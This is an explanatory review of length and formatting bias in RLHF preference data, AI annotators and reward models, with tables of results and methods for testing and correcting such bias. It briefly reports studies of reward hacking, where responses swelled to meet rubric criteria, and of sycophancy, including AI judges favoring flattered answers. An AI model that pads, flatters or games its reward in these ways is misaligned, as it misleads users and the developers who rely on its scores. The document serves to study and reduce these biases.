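| Prompt to GPT-4 | People | AI annotator | AI annotator, length-controlled | People, references of similar length |
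|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The length-controlled rates are much further from people's original choices than the uncontrolled rates are, but the last column is a fairer comparison because the lengths there were similar. Compared with that column, the regression was off by about two points for detailed responses, six for concise ones and ten for those written to improve quality. The ten-point error suggests that the correction removed some real quality along with the length.

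### Style preferences across seven datasets

Style control works only for features that someone thought to include. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds them automatically:

1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's represents how the two differ.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to describe these differences using only 32 features, with about four active for each pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.
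3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the label, with the difference in word count held constant.

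They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. The table gives some of the largest or most relevant results. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
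| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 |
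| Tulu 3 | Has no headings, lists or bold text | −13 |

The 19-point effect of formatting in LMArena seems to contradict LMSYS's finding that formatting mattered little once length was controlled. There are several likely reasons. Each LMSYS coefficient measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in one kind of formatting, while Movva and colleagues compared pairs by which response had more formatting overall. Movva and colleagues also left out technical prompts, and their regression doesn't control for which model wrote each response. If better models also use more formatting, part of the 19-point effect comes from their quality.

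Each dataset has its own features, so Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same list of features. Annotators in all five tended to prefer direct answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's annotators tended to prefer an informal tone, while PRISM's disliked it more than anything else on the list.

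Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets, in which opposing preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably. The datasets also used different prompts, so the conflicts don't prove that the annotators had different tastes. The same annotator might welcome slang under a Reddit post but find it out of place in a conversation about abortion.

**Refusals.** LMArena's users voted against refusals even when the request was toxic and the other response was unsafe. This affects estimates of length bias because refusals are usually short. Movva and colleagues found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of LMArena's pairs. If the refusal was always the shorter response and lost 80% of the time, longer responses would win 52.6% of all pairs even if length made no difference in the rest. LMSYS doesn't include refusals in its four style features, but it mentions words associated with refusal as a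 possible addition.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its other scores didn't change significantly. Relabeling also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points in the chatbot rankings and moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

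**Irrelevant topics.** Annotators in Community Alignment tended to disfavor responses that mentioned sustainability, probably because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. The prompts asked for things like outfit ideas or help building a website, and one of the deliberately diverse responses would bring up the environment anyway. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalize the subject even when the user asks about it.

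Movva and colleagues estimate that most annotators in the Community Alignment dataset prefer lists to paragraphs, but that 18% prefer paragraphs. The dataset identifies its annotators, so they could give each annotator a separate coefficient for each feature, assuming that these coefficients follow a normal distribution. For prose over lists, the average coefficient was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. The 18% comes from this fitted distribution, not from a count of people who consistently chose paragraphs.

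The preference for paragraphs also varied significantly with age, gender and education, but the test has no term for individual annotators, so it probably overstates the certainty of these group differences. Learning each annotator's preference directly is more promising. Adjusting only the paragraph coefficient, using up to 16 of an annotator's conversations, improved predictions of that person's other choices by a small but significant amount.

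Many people have real preferences about formatting, and a chatbot should respect them. Style preferences are a problem when they outweigh content, or when a single reward applies the majority's taste to everyone.

On average, the method's features recovered about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The features represent the responses without the prompt, so they can't capture whether a response answers the question correctly. The method also controls for length, so its results show which other features matter but don't measure length bias.

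### Pairs that differ in one feature

Regression can't control for qualities that nobody measured. An experiment can come closer to isolating one feature by changing it and leaving the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, for instance making it longer while changing "nothing else", then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Annotators compared the two rewritten versions, so any accidental effects of rewriting would be present in both.

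For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with the majority vote of three people deciding each pair. The vagueness queries were about research on language processing, and three of the researchers judged those pairs. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, also scored the pairs. The table shows how often each chose the version with the added feature.

| Added feature | People | Reward models |
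|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Structure, such as lists | About 90% | About 90% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Somewhat less than people |
| Vagueness | Much less than the reward models | 61% |

The reward models and the human majority chose the flattering version at similar rates, but they disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs. They disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, and on about 15% for structure.

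Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as annotators. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training set, the structured response was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. Where only one response contained jargon, it was preferred in 54.4% of pairs. A reward model can strengthen a weak tendency like this. Across the five features in the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

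The human results on length are less reliable than they look. Removing ties and three-way splits left 89 length pairs, and the reported agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only 14. Many participants probably had little preference, and majority voting exaggerates weak preferences. If each person chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority of three would choose it 34% of the time. The gap between people and reward models is still too large for this effect or chance to explain.

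The participants may also have been unusually careful. They had passed a screening test for AI tasks, judged at most three pairs per study, and had to justify each choice in writing. An annotator who judges hundreds of pairs might notice padding less often.

### Whether people or AI annotators favor length more

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* provides the most direct evidence that AI has a stronger length bias than people do. When extra words add nothing, people tend to choose the shorter response, while reward models and AI annotators are more likely to choose the longer one. AlpacaEval is consistent with this, since correcting its results for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, when Arena did not yet control for style. If AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge and Arena's voters had favored longer responses equally, correcting only AlpacaEval should have made the rankings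 less similar. But the comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Some developers may also have optimized their models for AlpacaEval, which would produce the same pattern.

Other evidence suggests that people and AI annotators respond about equally to length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, switching GPT-4 from concise to detailed responses raised its win rate by 51 points with people and 50 points with the AI annotator. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not control for length because they had found similar biases in people. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, crowdworkers, experts and language models judged deliberately flawed answers, and factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than being too short did.

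These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of length. A detailed response usually contains information that a concise one leaves out, and both people and AI annotators value that information. Padding adds only words, and people seem better than AI annotators at telling it from useful detail. Length bias, strictly defined, is a preference for the longer of two equally good responses, and the evidence suggests that AI annotators have more of it than people. The evidence doesn't show that they give more weight than people do to the useful detail that often comes with length.

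There is little sign that people and models differ in how much they prefer formatting. In the rewritten pairs, people and reward models chose the structured version equally often. Among the seven datasets, unformatted responses did worse with both the human annotators in Community Alignment and GPT-4o in Tulu 3. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI annotators' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, but it had no human comparison, so it can't show that people would do better.

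All the AI annotators in these direct comparisons are at least a year old, and newer models may handle padding differently. A developer can test a newer model by having it and people label the same pairs, some unedited, some with padding added, and some with unnecessary words removed. About 800 pairs of each kind are enough to detect a five-point difference between people and the AI at roughly the 95% confidence level, and fewer may be enough if people and the AI usually agree.

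The choice of annotator could determine whether the reward model favors or penalizes padding. If an AI annotator chose the padded version 60% of the time, a reward model fitted to its labels would score that version 0.41 higher than the shorter one. A model fitted to labels from individual people who chose the padded version 39% of the time would score it 0.45 lower.

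## Testing a reward model for length bias

Policy training can turn a seemingly small length bias in a reward model into a large change in how much a chatbot writes. Scoring a padded response 0.41 higher than a shorter one can have this effect, and so can half that difference. Developers should therefore measure how a reward model responds to length before they train a policy on it.

### How a slight preference grows

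Suppose the starting model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with mean m and standard deviation s. The reward is w × L, where L is the length, plus other terms unrelated to length. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that rises with exp(reward/β), so the probability of length L becomes proportional to

exp(−(L − m)² / 2s²) × exp(wL/β)

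Completing the square shows that this is proportional to

exp(−(L − m − ws²/β)² / 2s²)

This is a normal distribution with the same spread as before, but a different mean:

shift in mean length = w × s² / β

If we measure length in standard deviations, s is 1 and the shift is w/β. Suppose annotators choose a response 55% of the time when it is one standard deviation longer than an equally good one. Then w is 0.20, and with β at 0.1 the mean shifts by two standard deviations. If the starting model's responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, the trained policy's responses average 300 tokens, which is longer than about 98% of the starting model's responses.

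The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it grows with the square of the shift and so is small at first. A shift of two standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 2, which means a penalty of 0.2 when β is 0.1, while the extra length adds 0.4 to the reward. Length can also keep growing until it reaches the token limit, whereas the share of bulleted lists in the earlier example, which the same 55% preference raised from 50% to 88%, could never exceed 100%.

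The result assumes that response lengths are normally distributed, but real lengths aren't. They can't be negative, and most models write a few very long responses, which make the shift larger. A token limit makes it smaller. The result also assumes that the slope w stays the same for responses longer than any in the preference data. Training has to reach the best policy, though many runs stop well before that, and length has to be unrelated to everything else the reward measures, which is rarely true.

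*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula for several related features. It implies that responses can get longer even if the reward model ignores length. Suppose the reward depends only on completeness, rising by 0.20 per standard deviation, and completeness has a 0.5 correlation with length. With β at 0.1, the best policy's responses are one standard deviation longer.

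A more general formula comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which is mainly about chatbots that agree with users' mistakes. For any bounded feature of a response, the best policy changes its average by

Cov(feature, exp(reward/β)) / average of exp(reward/β)

where both parts are calculated over the starting model's responses. If β is large, this is approximately Cov(feature, reward)/β. If β is small, a few responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the result and even reverse its direction.

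*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a likely example of responses growing because the reward favored a feature related to length. The reward came from lists of criteria, and responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting the criteria that required something to be absent. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the formula. Longer responses after training therefore don't by themselves show that the reward model has a length bias.

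### The first detailed experiments

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of length in RLHF. It used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, small and old by current standards, and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack uses upvotes to label answers from the technical site Stack Exchange. RLCD has no annotators. A language model wrote one response to a normal prompt and another to a prompt asking for an unhelpful one, and the first was labeled as preferred.

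For each source, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after policy training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
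| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the third row, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. The 2% is rough because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%. Stack's share is probably higher because of the 256-token limit on responses. Its starting model already wrote long answers, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

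This method also attributes to length the effects of anything correlated with it. If a response scores higher because it covers an extra point, and covering that point takes 40 more tokens, the gain counts as an effect of length.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what a response says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained toward these targets won almost as often as those trained on the learned reward, or slightly more often. AI annotators built on OpenAI's models judged all these comparisons, and they may have had a length bias of their own. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, so a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

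But the judges' preference for length can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained with the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy learned to reach the target by writing more descriptively. The learned reward was barely more useful than a crude rule by these judges' ratings, but the experiment doesn't show that extra words were the only improvement.

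### Balanced labels and biased rewards

The labels in these datasets favored longer responses only moderately, but the reward models relied heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues measured this reliance by sampling eight responses to each prompt and calculating the correlation between reward and length among the eight. They also trained reward models on balanced data, in which the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount.

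| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the original reward model was only about six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response. After balancing, the reward model's accuracy was 52.6%, which is worse than that rule and only slightly better than guessing. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because balancing discards training pairs, and a model that ignored length would lose an easy source of accuracy if the test pairs still favored longer responses. But accuracy this low suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length from these labels.

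RLCD's balanced data no longer favored longer responses overall, but the correlation between reward and length barely fell. Developers therefore need to test the reward model as well as the labels. A feature that often accompanies length in the preferred responses could produce this result, even if the longer response is preferred exactly half the time.

Singhal and colleagues also followed the reward models' predictions through several rounds of training. For most pairs, the two responses' scores stayed close. When a model strongly favored one response, it was usually the longer one, including in most of the model's confident mistakes. Length seems to have been easy to learn from a small number of pairs, while the other reasons for people's choices were much harder.

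DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets (from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT), so the problem isn't specific to PPO. But it does depend on what the labels measure. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels had a within-prompt correlation of about −0.3 between reward and length, and training a policy with it did not make responses longer. Refusals are both short and harmless, so these labels were less likely to teach the reward model to favor length.

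### How few biased pairs are enough

If reward models pick up easy features from a few pairs, a small amount of biased data should change them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this with formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took pairs from UltraFeedback and removed any with bold text or lists, depending on the experiment. Then they added a few pairs in which both responses had the same content but only the preferred one had the formatting.

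Each reward model was tested on 200 new pairs of the same kind, with ties counted as half a win. An unbiased model should choose the formatted response about 50% of the time.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs are unusually effective because only formatting can explain their labels. The rest of the data also contained no formatted responses that lost, so nothing offset their effect. In an ordinary dataset, where responses with bold text sometimes lose, the same 500 pairs would probably have less effect.

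When Zhang and colleagues trained policies on a reward model biased toward bold text and lists, the policies used more of both. The increase was larger with PPO and with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new responses from the current policy than with ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of responses. After training on 20,000 prompts, the version that collects new responses was about as biased as ordinary DPO was after 60,000, and its bias kept growing. Scoring the policy's latest responses during training creates more chances to reinforce the features the reward model favors.

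A reward model that has been corrected for some biases can still have others. Zhang and colleagues tested an open reward model whose developers had retrained it to reduce several biases other than a preference for lists. The retrained model scored the list version higher 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% before the retraining.

### Same content, different length

The most direct test of a reward model uses pairs with the same content and different lengths, like the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. This is faster than testing annotators, since a reward model can score thousands of pairs in minutes. It also measures the size of the preference. Two reward models might both score the longer version higher 60% of the time, one by an average of 0.05 and the other by an average of 2. The first would barely change the policy, while the second could change it drastically. Developers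 should therefore report the average difference in score as well as the win rate.

The size of the difference is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, although it changes no ranking. Reward models vary greatly in scale. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferred responses on the RewardBench 2 benchmark outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.7 under one open reward model and 2.8 under another. A β of 0.1 would therefore restrain a policy much less if it were trained with the first model.

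### Padding and correctness

A reward model may reasonably score a padded answer lower, since people also tend to choose the shorter of two versions when the extra words add nothing. But it is clearly an error when length outweighs correctness. Fein and colleagues tested for this error with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They had a small Llama model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, raising its average length to 477 words.

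The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The first dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The others are recent and were among the best open reward models on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
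| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |

The old reward model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length. Its 83.7% came from a preference for long answers. All four newer models instead favored short answers. The Allen Institute for AI's model scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' attempts to remove the old preference for length from their training data, which may have gone too far.

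That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is narrow. It includes only one older model, which differs from the others in design as well as age, and three of the four newer models share Skywork's training process. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes into the long solutions. A good reward model would lower the score for those mistakes, while the old one would not.

A developer can check for this by lengthening the wrong solutions too. If padding lowers the scores of right and wrong solutions by about the same amount, the reward model is penalizing length. If only the correct solutions' scores fall, the rewriting probably damaged those solutions. The long wrong solutions also help detect the usual bias toward long answers, since a reward model with that bias will often score them above short correct ones.

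### Correlation within prompts

Rewritten responses may not resemble what a policy would write, so developers should also look at ordinary responses. The usual measure is the correlation between reward and length, but it can be badly misleading if it combines responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 |
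| A request for an essay | 400, 500, 600 | 9, 8, 7 |

For each prompt, the shorter response always scores higher, and the correlation between length and reward is exactly −1. But the pooled correlation across all six responses is 0.89, because the essays are longer and have higher rewards. This difference between prompts doesn't affect training, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the average reward for each prompt, and the policy controls only its response to a given prompt.

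The *within-prompt correlation* avoids this problem. The developer draws many responses to each prompt, calculates the correlation separately for each prompt, and averages the results. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 responses per prompt from a very small Llama model:

| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
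| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The pooled correlations suggest that all five reward models favor long responses, including the four that penalized padding. These correlations come from a different set of responses, but the gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations was also large when both were measured on the same responses. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when pooled and about 0.10 within prompts.

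A pooled test can also make a failed correction look successful. Lamparth and colleagues describe a published method that reduced the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, all four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these correlations were larger in magnitude than before it.

In *best-of-N* sampling, a developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If reward and length are jointly normal, the expected increase in length, in standard deviations, is the within-prompt correlation times the expected maximum of N standard normal values. For 64 responses that maximum is about 2.34, so a correlation of 0.168 lengthens the chosen response by about 0.4 standard deviations.

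Even a strong within-prompt correlation doesn't prove bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers against lists of criteria, and the median correlation between length and score on the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and both averaged scores of about 0.87. Longer answers to a given question tended to meet more criteria, but a wordier style didn't raise scores. The judges were not reward models, but the same pattern could occur in a reward model trained on good labels.

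### Combining the tests

The tests are most useful together because equal-content pairs measure the effect of length alone, while within-prompt correlation also includes the effects of features that come with length. The amplification formula puts both measurements on the same scale.

Suppose a developer samples responses from the model that policy training will start from. Among responses to the same prompt, length has a standard deviation of 80 tokens, reward has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between them is 0.2. (These figures are invented.) The reward then rises by 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.30, for each standard deviation of length. With β at 0.1, the formula predicts that responses will grow by three standard deviations, or 240 tokens.

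The developer then scores pairs of responses that have the same content but differ in length by 80 tokens, and the longer version scores only 0.05 higher. Length alone would therefore add half a standard deviation, or 40 tokens. The other 200 tokens would come from features that accompany length, such as completeness, extra caveats or lists.

These predictions are better treated as warnings than as forecasts, because a shift of three standard deviations takes the policy far beyond most of the responses that the developer tested. But they are a good reason for the developer to read some of the long, high-scoring responses and check whether the extra text is useful. If it is, a penalty large enough to prevent all 240 tokens of growth would also remove content that users want.

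## Correcting for length and style

After correction, a reward model should give no credit for extra length when the content stays the same. Long and short responses need not score equally overall, because a long response may deserve a higher score for including an explanation that the user needs.

### The cost of treating every prompt alike

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right length depends on the prompt. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants a fuller response than someone who asks what gives garlic its spice. Most corrections, however, reduce the influence of length by the same amount for every prompt.

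To measure the cost, they trained four reward models on WebGPT. One had no correction. Another used the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues, which had also reduced accuracy in the original experiments. A third, ODIN, scored length and quality separately and discarded the length score. Their own method keeps the length score but lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

reward = quality score(x, y) + p(x) × length score(x, y)

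| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy when people chose the longer response | Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | Average tokens after policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 206 |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 228 |

Balancing the data made responses much shorter than the starting model's, which averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o preferred the uncorrected policy to the balanced one in 45% of comparisons and the reverse in 25%. The prompt-dependent policy beat the uncorrected one, 37% to 28%.

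Lower accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer response does not necessarily mean the reward model is worse. Any reward model that relies less on length will get more of those pairs wrong, including pairs where the annotators had no good reason to choose the longer response. Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" if the longer response won and "length-neutral" otherwise, regardless of what the prompt required. Overall accuracy is better evidence, and with two other base models the new method lost its advantage over the uncorrected reward model. It scored 0.3 and 1.2 points lower, though still two to five points higher than the other corrections.

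The prompt-dependent weight, p(x), also comes from the same labels. If annotators reward padding on open-ended questions, p(x) will be high for those questions and the reward model will keep rewarding padding. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a general limit, because comparing several annotators can separate real reasons from irrelevant ones only if no irrelevant feature influences all of them. If every annotator likes padding, the developer can't distinguish padding from quality using their labels alone and has to add information from elsewhere, such as better instructions or pairs known to have the same content.

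### Instructions to annotators

Changing the annotators' instructions is the easiest correction, but it has the least evidence behind it. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave eight college students a guideline that listed "Efficiency and Brevity" alongside clarity, relevance and the user's intent. But the students were comparing finished models, so the study doesn't show whether such a guideline improves training labels.

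Listing brevity as a virtue could also create the opposite bias, since annotators may credit a response for being short even when it leaves something out. A safer instruction would ask them to ignore words they could delete without losing anything the user needs, and to count a missing step as a fault. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people to apply a standard changed their labels more than rewording the question did, so annotators probably need worked examples too. The developer can test the new instruction by having annotators compare responses with padded versions of the same responses, before and after the change. If they choose the padded version about as often both times, the instruction hasn't worked.

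### Pairs that vary length or content alone

Instructions can't fix a dataset that already exists, but new pairs can dilute its bias. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generate such pairs in five steps:

1. Start with a pair in which a reward model prefers the longer response, A, to the shorter one, B.
2. Have a language model rewrite A at B's length and B at A's length, several times each, without changing what they mean.
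3. Score each rewritten response against the other original. If the reward model changes its mind in more than half of these comparisons, treat its first choice as length bias.
4. Add the comparisons that changed to the training data with the new winner. For example, B is now preferred to the shortened A.
5. Add pairs of equal length in which one response has worse content, for instance because the language model removed details or substituted wrong information. The original is always preferred.

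They applied this to 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was notably longer, and diagnosed length bias in 47% of them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new responses, and a small classifier checked whether they preserved the meaning. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

A policy trained with the corrected reward model wrote responses 45% shorter than one trained with the original. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, but length-controlled win rates can overstate the quality of concise models. The ordinary win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%, a difference that could be due to chance with 805 instructions. Still, maintaining the ordinary win rate with much shorter responses is a good result.

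The reward model itself still scored close to chance on RewardBench, a standard test in which guessing gives 50%. Its accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before the correction. On pairs from Chatbot Arena where people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it no longer chose the longer response by default but still did no better than guessing. The base model was small and old, so a stronger one might do better.

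Step 4 is the weakest part of the method, because the new label comes from the reward model that the developer is trying to repair. Kim and colleagues assume that when two responses have the same length, the difference in their reward scores reflects their content. If shortening A removed a necessary step and the classifier didn't detect it, the new pair will train the reward model to score A's content below B's. Having people label a few hundred of the changed pairs would show how often this happens.

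### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN needs no new data. A reward model normally ends with a single set of weights that turns its internal representation of a response into a score. Chen and colleagues gave it two sets, or "heads", one for quality (q) and one for length (ℓ). The two scores together have to predict the labels, and extra terms push them apart:

loss = −log σ((q + ℓ for the preferred response) − (q + ℓ for the other)) + |corr(q, length)| − corr(ℓ, length) + |w_q · w_ℓ|

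The correlation terms, which the method applies to both responses, push q toward zero correlation with length and ℓ toward perfect correlation. The last term keeps the heads' weights, w_q and w_ℓ, from pointing in similar directions. Policy training then uses only q.

On OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human rankings, this reduced the correlation between reward and length to −0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, from 70.1% to 69.2%. The eight students preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with a simple length penalty when both wrote responses of similar length. Changing the settings of policy training worked less well. A larger β kept responses shorter, but it also kept the policy close to its starting model and reduced the improvement in quality.

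However, the preference for length can remain even when the correlation is near zero. The table compares accuracy with and without ODIN in three experiments. The HH-RLHF figures come from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Longer response preferred: before → after | Shorter response preferred: before → after |
|---|---|---|
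| OpenAssistant | 86.8% → 82.4% | 39.3% → 45.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 80.1% → 78.7% | 58.7% → 60.0% |
| WebGPT | 80.6% → 54.9% | 35.8% → 61.0% |

ODIN barely changed the reward model on HH-RLHF and may have overcorrected on WebGPT. On OpenAssistant, it removed nearly all the correlation but left a 37-point gap between the two kinds of pair. Some gap is legitimate if longer responses are often better. But ODIN's loss uses pooled correlations, calculated across a batch of responses to mostly different prompts, so it has little direct control over how the reward model ranks two responses to the same prompt.

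Zero correlation between reward and length would be the wrong target, even within prompts. Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover all the features of a response that are statistically independent of its length. But complete responses tend to be longer, so a reward model limited to those features would not reward completeness, or at least not the part of it that varies with length.

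### Training on length instructions

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, try to teach the reward model to judge length by what the user asked for. In a preliminary test, they replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", and six reward models still chose the same response as with the real prompt in 88–92% of pairs. Although length strongly affected the scores, the same kind of model was no better than chance at recognizing which of two responses obeyed a length limit.

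Their method, Rc-BT, adds training pairs that contain one response and two prompts. For a preferred response y₁, they add a length limit that it breaks, which gives the prompt x⁻. For a rejected response y₂, they add a limit that it meets, which gives x⁺. The loss for these pairs is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x⁻, y₁)) − λ log σ(r(x⁺, y₂) − r(x, y₂))

where λ balances the two terms. The response is the same on both sides of each comparison, so its length alone can't explain the label. The reward model has to compare the length with the limit.

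Both terms are necessary. With only the first, the reward model can reduce the loss by lowering the score for any prompt that contains a length limit. Cai and colleagues observed this, with scores falling even when the response met the limit. Accuracy on ordinary quality judgments also dropped to nearly the uncorrected level.

To test the full method, Rc-BT, each test pair was rewritten twice by GPT-4o, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the better response 55.6% of the time without correction, 60.9% with ODIN and 72.4% with Rc-BT. In policy training with a Qwen reward model, Rc-BT produced responses less than half as long as the uncorrected version did. Its responses beat the starting model's 49% of the time, compared with 40% for the uncorrected version.

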